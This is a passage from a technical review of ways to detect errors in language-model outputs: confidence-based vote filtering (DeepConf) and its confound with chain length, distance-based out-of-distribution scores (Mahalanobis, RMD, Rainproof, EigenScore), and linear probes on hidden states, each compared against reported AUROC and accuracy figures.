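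The computation adds up because researchers often sample many chains for one problem and take the most common final answer (majority voting, or self-consistency). In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that voting raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 68% to 82% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems. This took 511 extra chains per problem and 100 million extra tokens. Their method, DeepConf, uses next-token probabilities to decide which chains to count in the vote and which to stop early.

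### Token confidence

DeepConf starts from a number for each position in the chain. With *p*(1) to *p*(k) for the probabilities of the *k* most likely next tokens, the token confidence is

*C* = −(1/*k*) Σⱼ ln *p*(j)

A high value means a peaked distribution. When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have probabilities near zero, whose logarithms are strongly negative, so the negated average is large. With *k* = 3, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11, close to the minimum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

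Like entropy, token confidence doesn't depend on which token the model drew, but it gives all *k* candidates equal weight, so the unlikely ones dominate the sum. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001 represent a nearly even choice between two tokens, yet their token confidence is 3.53, higher than for the near-certain case above. Entropy ranks the near-certain case as more certain, at 0.11 nats compared with 0.69. The usual setting is *k* = 20, where a tie between the top two candidates changes only two of the twenty terms. Token confidence therefore drops when many continuations are plausible, but it can miss a close choice between two tokens, such as a plus and a minus sign.

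### Windows, weights and filters

DeepConf averages token confidence over a sliding window, usually of 2,048 tokens, that advances one token at a time. A chain's lowest-window score is the smallest of these averages, and a softer version takes the mean of the lowest tenth. Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens, used because a chain can start well and still go wrong near its conclusion.

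Each chain's vote is weighted by its score. Weighting alone rarely changes the winner. If six chains that each score 10 answer 204 and four chains that each score 12 answer 210, then 204 still wins by 60 to 48. DeepConf therefore also keeps only the highest-scoring 90% or 10% of chains before the vote. In this example, keeping only the top four chains would make 210 the winner.

Fu and colleagues tested five open reasoning models from 2025, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on four mathematics competitions, and three of the models also on graduate-level science questions. They generated 4,096 chains per problem, drew 512 of them for each vote, and averaged 64 such draws. These are some of the results with tail confidence:

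| Accuracy (%) | Plain vote | Keep 90% | Keep 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 75.7 |
| Average of 23 combinations | 83.0 | 83.3 | 84.5 |

The headline result of 99.9% is a gain of 2.9 points, which is less than one problem on a set of 30. Averaging over 64 draws reduces the effect of chance in which chains enter the vote, but every draw uses the same 30 problems. Keeping the most confident 10% of chains beat the plain vote in 16 of the 23 combinations, lost in six and tied in one. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to cases where a model's most confident chains agree on a wrong answer.

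Filtering by mean confidence over the whole chain achieves most of the average gain without local scores. Keeping the most confident 10% of chains by this measure gives 83.9%, compared with 84.4% for the lowest-window score and 84.5% for tail confidence. Filtering by confidence in the first tenth of each chain gives 81.9%, which is worse than not filtering. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the opening tokens, which mostly restate the problem and plan.

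### Stopping a chain before it finishes

The lowest-window score suits early stopping because a minimum can only fall as a chain grows. Once a window average drops below the threshold, the finished chain would fail the filter anyway. The procedure for each problem is:

1. Write 16 warmup chains to the end and compute their lowest-window scores.
2. Set the threshold at the 90th percentile of these scores (the aggressive version, which corresponds to keeping 10%) or at the 10th percentile (the cautious version).
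3. Generate further chains, and stop any chain whose current window average falls below the threshold.
4. Stop sampling once the leading answer has 95% of the weighted vote, or at 512 chains.

With GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, the aggressive version used 84.7% fewer tokens than the plain vote and reached 97.9% accuracy. The 99.9% accuracy came from a separate test in which every chain ran to the end, so no single run achieved both that accuracy and the 84.7% saving. Across the 12 combinations of three models and four competitions, the aggressive version saved 44 to 85% of the tokens and changed accuracy by −0.9 to +7.8 points.

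Much of the token saving comes from step 4, which stops sampling once the answers agree. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, the plain vote used 200 million tokens. The aggressive version cut this to 140 million by stopping low-confidence chains, and then to 66 million with the agreement rule. The corresponding figures for the cautious version were 194 million and 88 million, so nearly all of its saving came from the agreement rule. Earlier methods already stopped once answers agreed, without using token confidence.

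### Ranking the chains by length

In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (October 2026), Mallappa asked whether the lowest-window score contains anything that a token count does not. Michael Hassid and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a model's shorter chains are more often correct. Mallappa sampled 8,000 chains of at most 8,192 tokens each from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. There were 16 chains for each of 200 problems from MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 300 from GSM8K.

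Mallappa computed the AUROC within each problem and averaged the results, so differences in difficulty between problems don't affect the score. This requires problems with both correct and wrong chains, which left 31 from MATH500 and 96 from GSM8K. The answers are numbers or expressions that a program can check, so the results avoid the length bias of word-overlap labels.

| AUROC within a problem | MATH500 | GSM8K |
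|---|---|---|
| Length, shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest-window score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest-window score, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To control for length, Mallappa fitted a line that predicts a chain's score from the logarithm of its length, relative to the other chains for the same problem, and ranked the chains by their residuals. This ranking was at chance on both benchmarks. The 95% interval for MATH500 is 0.372 to 0.607, so a modest effect is still possible there. The upper limit for GSM8K is 0.575.

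Adjusting for length could also remove real information. If a mistake leads the model to backtrack, the backtracking may both lower confidence and lengthen the chain, and the fitted line would then attribute their shared variation to length. Some evidence for this link comes from MATH500, where confidence fell by about 1.3 standard deviations at words like "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens. The dip had the same shape in correct and incorrect chains, but incorrect chains contained more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens, compared with 5.8). Even so, counting tokens ranks chains at least as well as confidence does.

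### Why the minimum falls as a chain grows

Scoring a chain by its lowest window average tends to give longer chains worse scores even when nothing has gone wrong in them, because the lowest of several averages is usually lower than a single one. With a 2,048-token window, a chain of 2,048 tokens has one window, while a chain of 6,144 tokens has three that don't overlap, plus all the overlapping windows that start between them. If the three averages are independent draws from one normal distribution, the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean.

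The size of this effect depends on how much the window averages vary. Suppose token confidences have a standard deviation of 4. If they are independent, the average of 2,048 of them has a standard deviation of 4/√2048, or about 0.09, and the lowest of three such averages is expected to be less than 0.1 below the mean. But real confidence drifts, staying high or low for hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a whole window can fall within a low stretch and have a low average. If this drift gives the window averages a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of three is expected to be 0.85 below the mean.

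Mallappa tested this within single chains, so that differences between chains couldn't affect the result. In chains of at least 6,144 tokens, the lowest-window score fell by 0.74 on MATH500 and by 0.40 on GSM8K as the measured part grew from the first 2,048 tokens to the first 6,144. Shuffling a chain's token confidences, which keeps every value but destroys the drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. Randomizing the timing of the slow and fast fluctuations while keeping their strength made the score fall further than in the real chains, by 1.10 on MATH500 and 0.75 on GSM8K. Ordinary drift is therefore enough to produce the fall, without a breakdown at any step of the reasoning.

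Among correct MATH500 chains, the rank correlation with length was −0.50 for the lowest-window score and −0.08 for mean confidence, which confirms that taking the minimum creates most of the dependence on length. On GSM8K, mean confidence also fell with length, with a rank correlation of −0.50. Three quarters of the answered GSM8K chains were shorter than one window, so their lowest-window score was the same as their mean confidence.

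Token confidence still carried some information about correctness after controlling for length. Incorrect chains had slightly more rapid fluctuation in confidence from token to token. A classifier trained on the fluctuations at different speeds had an AUROC of 0.601 on GSM8K after this adjustment, but only 0.509 on MATH500. A simpler score based on the fastest fluctuations did not improve on length alone when the two were combined.

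### How far the audit applies to DeepConf

The two studies tested quite different situations.

| | Fu and colleagues | Mallappa |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 to 120 billion parameters | 1.5 billion |
| Problems | Competitions, graduate science | MATH500, GSM8K |
| Chains per vote | 512 | 16 |
| Main outcome | Accuracy of the vote | AUROC within a problem |

A tenth of 512 chains is about 51, which is enough for a meaningful vote, but a tenth of 16 is only one or two. On MATH500, Mallappa's plain vote was right on 92.0% of problems, and at least one of the 16 chains was right on 92.5%, so even perfect selection could have gained only half a point. The possible gain was larger on GSM8K, where the vote was right on 91.0% of problems and at least one chain was right on 98.0%, but no confidence score consistently improved the vote there either.

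Mallappa also simulated early stopping on the finished chains, with four warmup chains per problem. On MATH500, at half the full compute, sampling fewer chains reached 90.0% and the best confidence rule reached 88.4%. On GSM8K, the methods were within 0.6 points of each other at every level from 40 to 70% of full compute. Mallappa acknowledges that these samples can't resolve gaps below about one point, and that the results don't show that DeepConf fails on larger models and harder problems.

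Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with 128 chains per question. Keeping only the top 10% by tail confidence lowered the vote's accuracy from 93.3 to 92.3% on GSM8K, from 94.7 to 93.7% on MATH, and from 81.7 to 74.7% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. This aggressive filter can therefore reduce accuracy even when about 13 chains remain. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, tested DeepConf on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With eight samples per GSM8K problem, DeepConf raised accuracy from 31.6 to 33.4%. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 brought the plain vote's accuracy to 41.3%.

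Fu and colleagues compared many confidence scores with each other and with the plain vote, but not with chain length. A simple experiment, still missing for large models, would be to filter the 4,096 chains they already generated per problem by token count. This would show how much of the gain depends on confidence. Longer chains have more chances to reach a low minimum confidence, but this doesn't explain their best result, because tail confidence uses a fixed number of tokens and takes no minimum. Tail confidence could still correlate with length for other reasons.

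Length can be a strong signal in larger models too. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.838 to 0.929 for length alone on MATH-500, across eight models. Gemma-3-27B, which had no special training for reasoning, had the highest. But outside the original domain, the AUROC for length fell in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220, more than for any other signal the researchers measured. A filter based on length therefore needs to be tested again for each kind of task.

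Repetition can also distort confidence. In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, Pathak, Chen and colleagues (2026) ranked chains by the average probability of their least likely tokens and had a language model grade the reasoning. For Phi-4-Reasoning, the grade fell from 81.5 out of 100 for the most confident half of the chains to 69.7 for the most confident tenth. Many of these chains contained a short solution followed by repetitive text, which is easy to predict and so raises the confidence score. The final answers in this tenth were still right 79.3% of the time, so in this case the most confident chains had mostly correct answers but poor reasoning.

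### Learning from the confidence curve

The lowest-confidence window and the tail average each capture only one feature of the confidence curve. In 2026, several groups tried to use more of the curve's shape, which makes it harder to tell whether a method is relying on the length of the reasoning chain.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics*, use a hand-designed score. They divide each chain into ten equal parts and subtract the average confidence in the first part from that in the last. Before the vote, they add a multiple of this gain to the chain's mean confidence, using a few labelled questions to set the multiple for each model. In four models on AIME 2025, confidence rose more in correct chains than in wrong ones, and the researchers report that the score improved voting on competition problems. They suggest that reinforcement learning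 causes the larger rise, since correct chains may begin in many ways but end in the same answer, which the training then reinforces. They remain open to other explanations.

Dividing chains into tenths puts chains of 5,000 and 20,000 tokens on the same scale. The difference in confidence between the start and end of a chain also doesn't automatically fall with length, as the minimum does. But neither property fully controls for length. If long chains tend to end with lower confidence whether or not they are right, the difference partly measures length. Ruling this out requires comparing chains of similar length.

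Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, on the confidences of the last 2,048 tokens in each chain, using separate questions for training and testing. It had a higher AUROC than tail confidence at every input length they tried. In the vote, it raised accuracy from 93.3 to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7 to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7 to 82.4% on MMLU. With 300 test questions per benchmark, these gains are about two, one and two questions, respectively.

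Liu and colleagues don't report a baseline that predicts correctness from chain length alone. Chains shorter than 2,048 tokens are padded, and a mask keeps the padding out of the network's final average. The network could still recognize a short chain if its opening, which is part of the input, looks different from the middle of a chain. In Mallappa's data from the same model, 44% of the answered MATH500 chains and 75% of the answered GSM8K chains were shorter than 2,048 tokens. Liu and colleagues restricted one analysis to longer chains and found that the network's internal vectors separated correct from incorrect chains better than the raw confidences did. Padding can't explain that result, but length might, because these chains still vary in length.

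Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, used 30 features, including the average uncertainty early, midway and late in a chain and the slope of a line fitted to the whole uncertainty curve. Some features require the gradient of a token's probability with respect to the model's weights, so the full method needs more than logged probabilities. Classifiers that used only entropy did nearly as well. On GSM8K, logistic regression reached AUROCs of 0.727 to 0.807 for five models of up to 8 billion parameters. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, the range was 0.519 to 0.799. A classifier that uses slope can be relying partly on chain length, because the same total decline spread over twice as many tokens has half the slope per token.

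Grünefeld and colleagues' classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K from the first 300 tokens, whereas DeepConf found the start of a chain uninformative. The results may differ because Grünefeld and colleagues generated one chain per question, so early uncertainty can help the classifier by indicating which questions are hard, while DeepConf compares chains for the same question, where difficulty is constant. The first 300 tokens may also be most of the chain if the model writes short solutions.

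*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) includes a length baseline, but its signal is the model's uncertainty about the final answer after each reasoning step, measured using about 1,500 tokens per question. Accepting only the 73.7% of questions on which this uncertainty fell steadily raised accuracy by 5.8 points, while selecting by chain length raised it by 2.6 points.

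*U-Space* (2026) tests the effect of length by keeping the question and answer fixed and extending the reasoning without adding information that should change the model's certainty. Some scores still rose or fell with the added length, depending on how they combined the tokens, while a score that used only one token stayed nearly constant. The same test would work on NeuralConf or any other trained classifier, since a score that changes when only the padding grows depends at least partly on length.

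## Distance between a new hidden state and familiar ones

Unlike detectors such as HALT and NeuralConf, distance methods don't need answers labelled right or wrong. They collect the hidden states a model computes on familiar material, describe where these states lie and how widely they spread, and flag any new output whose state lies far from them. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. Using it to detect errors assumes that a model makes more mistakes on material unlike its training data.

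### Mahalanobis distance

Straight-line distance is a poor measure here, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. Let *μ* be the average of the familiar states and *Σ* their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. The score for a new state *x* is

MD(*x*) = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)

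This treats the familiar states as one Gaussian, a single bell-shaped cloud. (Strictly, the formula gives the squared distance, which ranks outputs the same way.)

Some states are far from the average in a way that is common in any text, so Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, subtract a second distance. It comes from a background Gaussian, fitted to broad, general text:

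RMD(*x*) = MD(*x*) − MD₀(*x*)

A positive relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) suggests unfamiliar material, and a negative one suggests familiar material. Suppose the Gaussians for the familiar and background states both have their mean at (0, 0). The standard deviations along the first and second axes are 2 and 0.5 for the familiar states, and 2 and 4 for the background states.

| State | Straight-line distance | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
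|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B = (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | 0.25 | 15.75 |
| C = (8, 0) | 8 | 16 | 16 | 0 |

A and B are equally far from the mean, but B has the higher score because familiar states rarely lie that far out along the second axis. B and C have the same Mahalanobis distance, and only a comparison with the background distinguishes them, because B would be ordinary for general text while C is just as unusual for it.

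The formula needs the inverse of *Σ*, which doesn't exist if there are fewer familiar examples than entries in the state. A state of 4,096 numbers therefore requires more than 4,096 examples, or an approximation of the inverse. Once the inverse has been computed, each score takes very little computation.

### Summaries and translations, 2022

Ren and colleagues worked at Google with encoder–decoder models, in which a separate network reads the input and the decoder writes the output. Their procedure for outputs was:

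1. Run the reference outputs from the training data through the decoder. Average the final-layer states over the tokens of each output, and fit the familiar Gaussian to these averages.
2. Let the model write outputs for a broad collection of web text, average the states in the same way, and fit the background Gaussian.
3. For a new output, average the states and compute the RMD.

They computed a similar score for inputs, using the encoder's states. Their summarization model, PEGASUS, was fine-tuned on BBC news articles. In the next table, AUROC measures how well a score separates BBC articles from inputs from other sources, not how well it finds errors.

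| Source of the document | Perplexity | MD of output | RMD of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity was below chance on CNN and Daily Mail, which means the model tended to be more confident there than on BBC articles. A common failure was to summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". The higher confidence may be partly because a stock phrase like this is easy to predict once it has begun.

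A model trained to translate English to French was tested on nine other collections of text. The output RMD had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.96 on eight of them, while perplexity had AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.66 across all nine. On the ninth, a collection of legal texts, the RMD's AUROC was only 0.355. These texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them well. The distance may therefore have reflected their familiarity to the model more accurately than the label "new domain" did.

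Ren and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict output quality. They measured summary quality with crowd workers' ratings from 1 to 5, and translation quality with BLEURT, a trained metric. The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is positive here if scores indicating higher risk go with worse outputs. "Mixed" combines familiar and unfamiliar sources.

| | Summaries, BBC only | Summaries, mixed | Translations, familiar only | Translations, mixed |
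|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| RMD of output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Both combined | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |

The distance barely predicts quality among summaries of BBC articles. It predicts quality well on the mixture because the sources differ in average quality, and a score that only identified the source would show a similar pattern. Perplexity has the opposite weakness, since its correlation with quality fell to 0.068 on the chat dialogues.

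The combined score adds an output's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance, so an output with higher perplexity than 80% of the others and a higher distance than 30% scores 110. Withholding the outputs with the highest combined scores left better average quality than withholding by either score alone at almost every withholding rate. This removed most Reddit and chat summaries first, and almost no BBC or CNN summaries until 30% of all outputs had been withheld. For translation, distance alone beat perplexity alone only when more than 65% of the outputs were withheld.

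The researchers expected the method to work on decoder-only models such as GPT-3 but did not test it on them.

### Several clusters, and Rainproof

A single Gaussian describes the familiar states poorly if they form several separate clusters. Suppose half of them lie around (−5, 0) and half around (5, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Their overall mean is (0, 0), and the variance along the first axis is 26. A new state at (0, 0) is far from both clusters, yet its Mahalanobis distance is zero, while a typical familiar state at (5, 0) has a distance of 0.96. Subtracting a background distance doesn't fix this, because the relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) can't be positive when the original distance is zero.

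Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022) raise this objection in *RAINPROOF*, based on a two-dimensional plot showing several clusters of encoder states from translation models. The plot supports the objection for those models but doesn't show how much using a Gaussian reduces accuracy.

The paper's own method, Rainproof, uses only output probabilities. The version without reference data measures how far each next-token distribution is from a uniform one and averages the results over the output. One such measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the entropy. For the four tokens in the Paris table, that is 1.39 − 0.86 = 0.53 nats. Rainproof uses the Rényi divergence, which generalizes this measure and can give more weight to unlikely tokens.

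The rule flags outputs with a high score, which, taken literally, means unusually peaked distributions, although the paper also describes the score as average uncertainty. Copying could explain why peaked distributions indicate unreliable outputs. The Spanish-to-English model returned a Catalan sentence unchanged, and copied text is easy to predict.

The second version averages the next-token distributions over each familiar output and stores the results. It scores a new output by its divergence from the closest stored average, so the familiar outputs don't have to form a single cluster. Storing more than about 1,200 examples made little difference.

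The first three columns below are averages over small translation models and a dialogue model. The last column is for BLOOMZ, a decoder-only language model. The unfamiliar language was German, which BLOOMZ had no specific training on.

| AUROC for unfamiliar input | New language | New subject | New type of dialogue | BLOOMZ, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainproof, no reference data | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
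| Rainproof, with reference data | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The best version of Rainproof beats the Mahalanobis distance in every column, so detecting unfamiliar input doesn't require hidden states. But the best version varies by column, and all the scores are much weaker on BLOOMZ.

### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

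A model can err on familiar material and succeed on new material. A model that learned "Sydney" from its training text will answer "What is the capital of Australia?" wrongly, even though the question is ordinary and the hidden state looks familiar. A translation model can handle a legal text well without having seen one in training.

Unfamiliarity predicts errors better when the gap between the model's error rates on unfamiliar and familiar material is larger. For example, a detector might perfectly separate 100 familiar questions from 100 unfamiliar ones. If the model gets 10% of the familiar questions and 90% of the unfamiliar ones wrong, the detector's AUROC for errors is 0.90. If the error rates are 20% and 40%, the same detector's AUROC is only 0.62.

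Darrin and colleagues observed both situations. They set each filter to discard about 20% of the familiar sentences and scored the remaining translations with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Without a filter, a new subject lowered the average BLEU only from 46.9 to 43.3, but a new language lowered it from 60.5 to 18.3.

| Average BLEU of the unfamiliar sentences kept | New subject | New language |
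|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43.1 | 20.6 |
| Rainproof, with reference data | 37.4 | 24.7 |
| Rainproof, no reference data | 46.2 | 33.6 |
| Sequence likelihood | 47.5 | 22.4 |

When only the subject changed, the reference version of Rainproof discarded 63% of the unfamiliar sentences, and the ones it kept had worse translations than the unfiltered set. The Mahalanobis filter discarded nearly as many, and the translations it kept were no better than the unfiltered set. Sequence likelihood was the weakest of these scores at detecting new subjects but left the best translations, partly because the researchers fine-tuned the translation model further for this baseline. When the language changed, nearly all the unfamiliar translations were poor, and every filter improved the average translation quality.

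Familiar inputs are also harder to define for a current general-purpose model. Darrin and colleagues chose translation models that come with their training sets, and the summarization model had a single fine-tuning dataset. Developers of large language models rarely publish their full training text, so users would have to build their own reference collection, perhaps from past questions in the same application. A large distance would then mean the question is new to the application, but the model may have been trained on thousands like it.

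### EigenScore

EigenScore drops the familiar collection and measures how far apart the states of repeated answers to the same question are. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, sampled ten answers per question and took the state at the last token of each, from the middle layer. For *K* answers, the score is

*E* = (1/*K*) log det(*Σ* + *αI*)

Here *Σ* is a *K* × *K* table with one row and one column per answer. Each cell is the inner product of two state vectors, after subtracting from each vector the mean of its own entries. The determinant is the squared volume that the resulting vectors span. It is close to zero if they all point the same way and grows as they spread out. The constant *α*, 0.001 in the experiments, keeps the logarithm finite when two vectors coincide.

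For two answers whose vectors have length 1 after the subtraction, *E* is −3.11 if the vectors are identical, −1.91 if their inner product is 0.99, and −0.14 if it is 0.5. For Gaussian data, the log-determinant equals the entropy up to scaling and a constant. EigenScore is therefore similar in purpose to semantic entropy but doesn't need a second model to compare meanings.

Its cost is mostly in generating the extra answers, since the determinant of a 10 × 10 table is trivial to compute. Results on one dataset improved up to about 15 answers, and the researchers recommend 20 as the best compromise. These are their AUROCs for LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023:

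| | Perplexity | Word overlap between samples | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.641 | 0.748 | 0.804 |
| SQuAD | 0.575 | 0.749 | 0.815 |
| Natural Questions | 0.740 | 0.738 | 0.765 |
| TriviaQA | 0.836 | 0.826 | 0.827 |

In the EigenScore experiments, an answer counted as correct if a language model's vector for it was close enough to the vector for the reference answer. No person checked these labels in the main experiments, so they are open to the same doubts as other automated labels. States from the final layer did significantly worse than states near the middle, so EigenScore only weakly supports recording the final hidden state.

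Like other scores based on agreement, EigenScore misses a mistake that the model repeats every time. To reduce this problem, Chen and colleagues clipped extreme values in the second-to-last layer during generation, because they suspected that these values made the model overconfident. With clipping, the AUROC rose by 0.006 to 0.012 in four tests, but they didn't report how many repeated mistakes this caught.

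*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) describes LLM-Check, a related method that needs less computation. It calculates a similar determinant from the token states within a single answer.

### Tests on newer models

EigenScore appears to fail completely in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026). The study tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, with weights compressed to 4 bits, on up to 400 items from each of four datasets. EigenScore's AUROC was between 0.433 and 0.529 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, whereas linear probes trained on correctness labels reached 0.904 to 1.000.

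However, the answers being tested came from the datasets rather than the models, typically as a right and a wrong answer to the same question, such as "Paris" and "Berlin" for the capital of France. The probes used states computed from these answers, but EigenScore used ten fresh samples generated from the question alone, so its score couldn't depend on which of the two answers was being tested. We should therefore expect an AUROC near 0.5 from this design, even if the score works perfectly on a model's own answers. Aiersilan also attributes the result to the design rather than the method. In addition, the study took the states from the last layer, where Chen and colleagues had found them less useful.

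Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran a fairer test, in which four models wrote their own answers and GPT-4o mini labelled them. The table gives average AUROCs over eight question-answering, two mathematics and two programming datasets.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Questions, EigenScore | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
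| Mathematics, perplexity | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics, EigenScore | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Programming, perplexity | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Programming, EigenScore | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

EigenScore performs worse than perplexity on question answering with all four models, although it was developed for that task and uses five extra answers that perplexity does not need. It outperforms perplexity on programming with three of the models and on mathematics with both Qwen models. Neither this benchmark nor Aiersilan's study includes the Mahalanobis distance.

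The set-up differs from the original in ways that probably made EigenScore perform worse. Li and colleagues sampled five answers instead of ten, used a temperature of 1 instead of 0.5, and averaged the states over each answer instead of taking the last token's. The labels also changed, so we can't tell from this test how much of the drop comes from the newer models.

The benchmark's main table contains more than 500 AUROCs, many of them close to 0.5 but none below it. A score with no signal should have an AUROC below 0.5 about half the time. This could be because the evaluation reversed a score whenever it ranked the answers the wrong way round, which would make the weakest results look better than they are.

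## Classifiers trained on hidden states

A probe estimates the probability of an error from a frozen model's hidden state, usually with only one weight per entry of that state. Because it is trained on labeled examples, it can learn to separate deviations that accompany wrong answers from harmless ones, which a distance method can't do without labels.

### Training a probe

The procedure has five steps:

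1. Have the model answer several thousand questions, and record its hidden states.
2. Label each answer right or wrong, by comparing it with a reference answer or by having a second model judge it.
3. Choose a layer and a token position, so that each answer yields one vector. The alternative is to pool several positions, usually by averaging their states.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the vector.
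5. Measure the AUROC on questions that played no part in training or in the choice of layer and position.

With *h* for the recorded state, *w* for the learned weights and *b* for a learned constant, the estimated probability of an error is

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),  σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ)

Suppose a layer's hidden state is (1, 3) after the model reads "Lyon" and (3, 1) after it reads "Paris". A probe with weights (−0.5, 1) and constant −1 computes 1.5 for "Lyon" and −1.5 for "Paris", which σ turns into error probabilities *p* of 0.82 and 0.18. Training adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss, which is −ln *p* for each wrong answer and −ln(1 − *p*) for each correct one.

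A probe on a state of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 adjustable values. With that many training answers or fewer, it can nearly always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random, so its score on the training set means little. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to limit how closely the probe can fit chance patterns in the training data. They can also check the probe by shuffling the labels and retraining it, which should lower its AUROC on new questions to 0.5.

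### Supplied statements and a model's own answers

Later papers usually trace this approach to Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They trained classifiers on hidden states to predict whether a statement the model had read or written was true. "Lying" is a stronger word than the method supports, because the labels record only whether a statement is false.

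In many later tests, researchers give the model questions with prewritten answers, some right and some wrong, and record its hidden states as it processes the text. This yields many labelled examples without anyone having to judge generated answers, but it is a different task from detecting the model's own errors.

When every question comes with both a right and a wrong answer, the question alone does not predict the label, so a probe that reads only the question must score 0.5. With a model's own answers, the same probe can do well by learning to recognize hard questions, on which models make more errors. Supplied errors are also easier to detect because the model may have given them low probability. If a model would answer "Paris" and the supplied wrong answer is "Berlin", the probe may respond to how unlikely "Berlin" is. The model's own mistakes are words that it gave enough probability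 to generate.

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tested supplied answers on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with three datasets. Logistic regression on hidden states from the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.952. The answers' word counts alone reached only 0.511 to 0.610, so length doesn't explain the result. The TruthfulQA part of the test may still be easier than it looks, because the dataset provides several answers to each question and the researchers' split balances the labels but doesn't ensure that all answers to a question stay together. A test answer could therefore closely resemble one from the training set.

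Probes usually have lower AUROCs on models' own answers than on supplied answers. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, trained linear probes on three Qwen3 models' answers to trivia, school mathematics and medical exam questions, with AUROCs from 0.514 to 0.821. The two studies use different models and questions, so the origin of the answers may not explain the whole gap. But high AUROCs on supplied answers, including those in Aiersilan's study of compressed models, don't reliably predict how well a probe will detect a model's own errors.

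### The tokens that state the answer

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) reports the most thorough early test on models' own answers. The test used four models from 2023 and 2024, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The ten datasets covered trivia, film roles, questions that combine several facts (with and without supporting documents), search queries with documents, two tests of what a pronoun refers to, logical inference between sentences, arithmetic and film reviews. The models gave free-form answers on nearly all of the datasets.

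A free answer raises the question of which token to use. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" decides whether the answer is right. Orgad and colleagues call such words the exact answer tokens and define them as the ones whose change would alter the answer's correctness. They trained a separate logistic regression for each position, choosing the layer on validation data. These are AUROCs for Mistral 7B Instruct:

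| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Pronouns (Winobias) | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit, whole answer | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Lowest logit, exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
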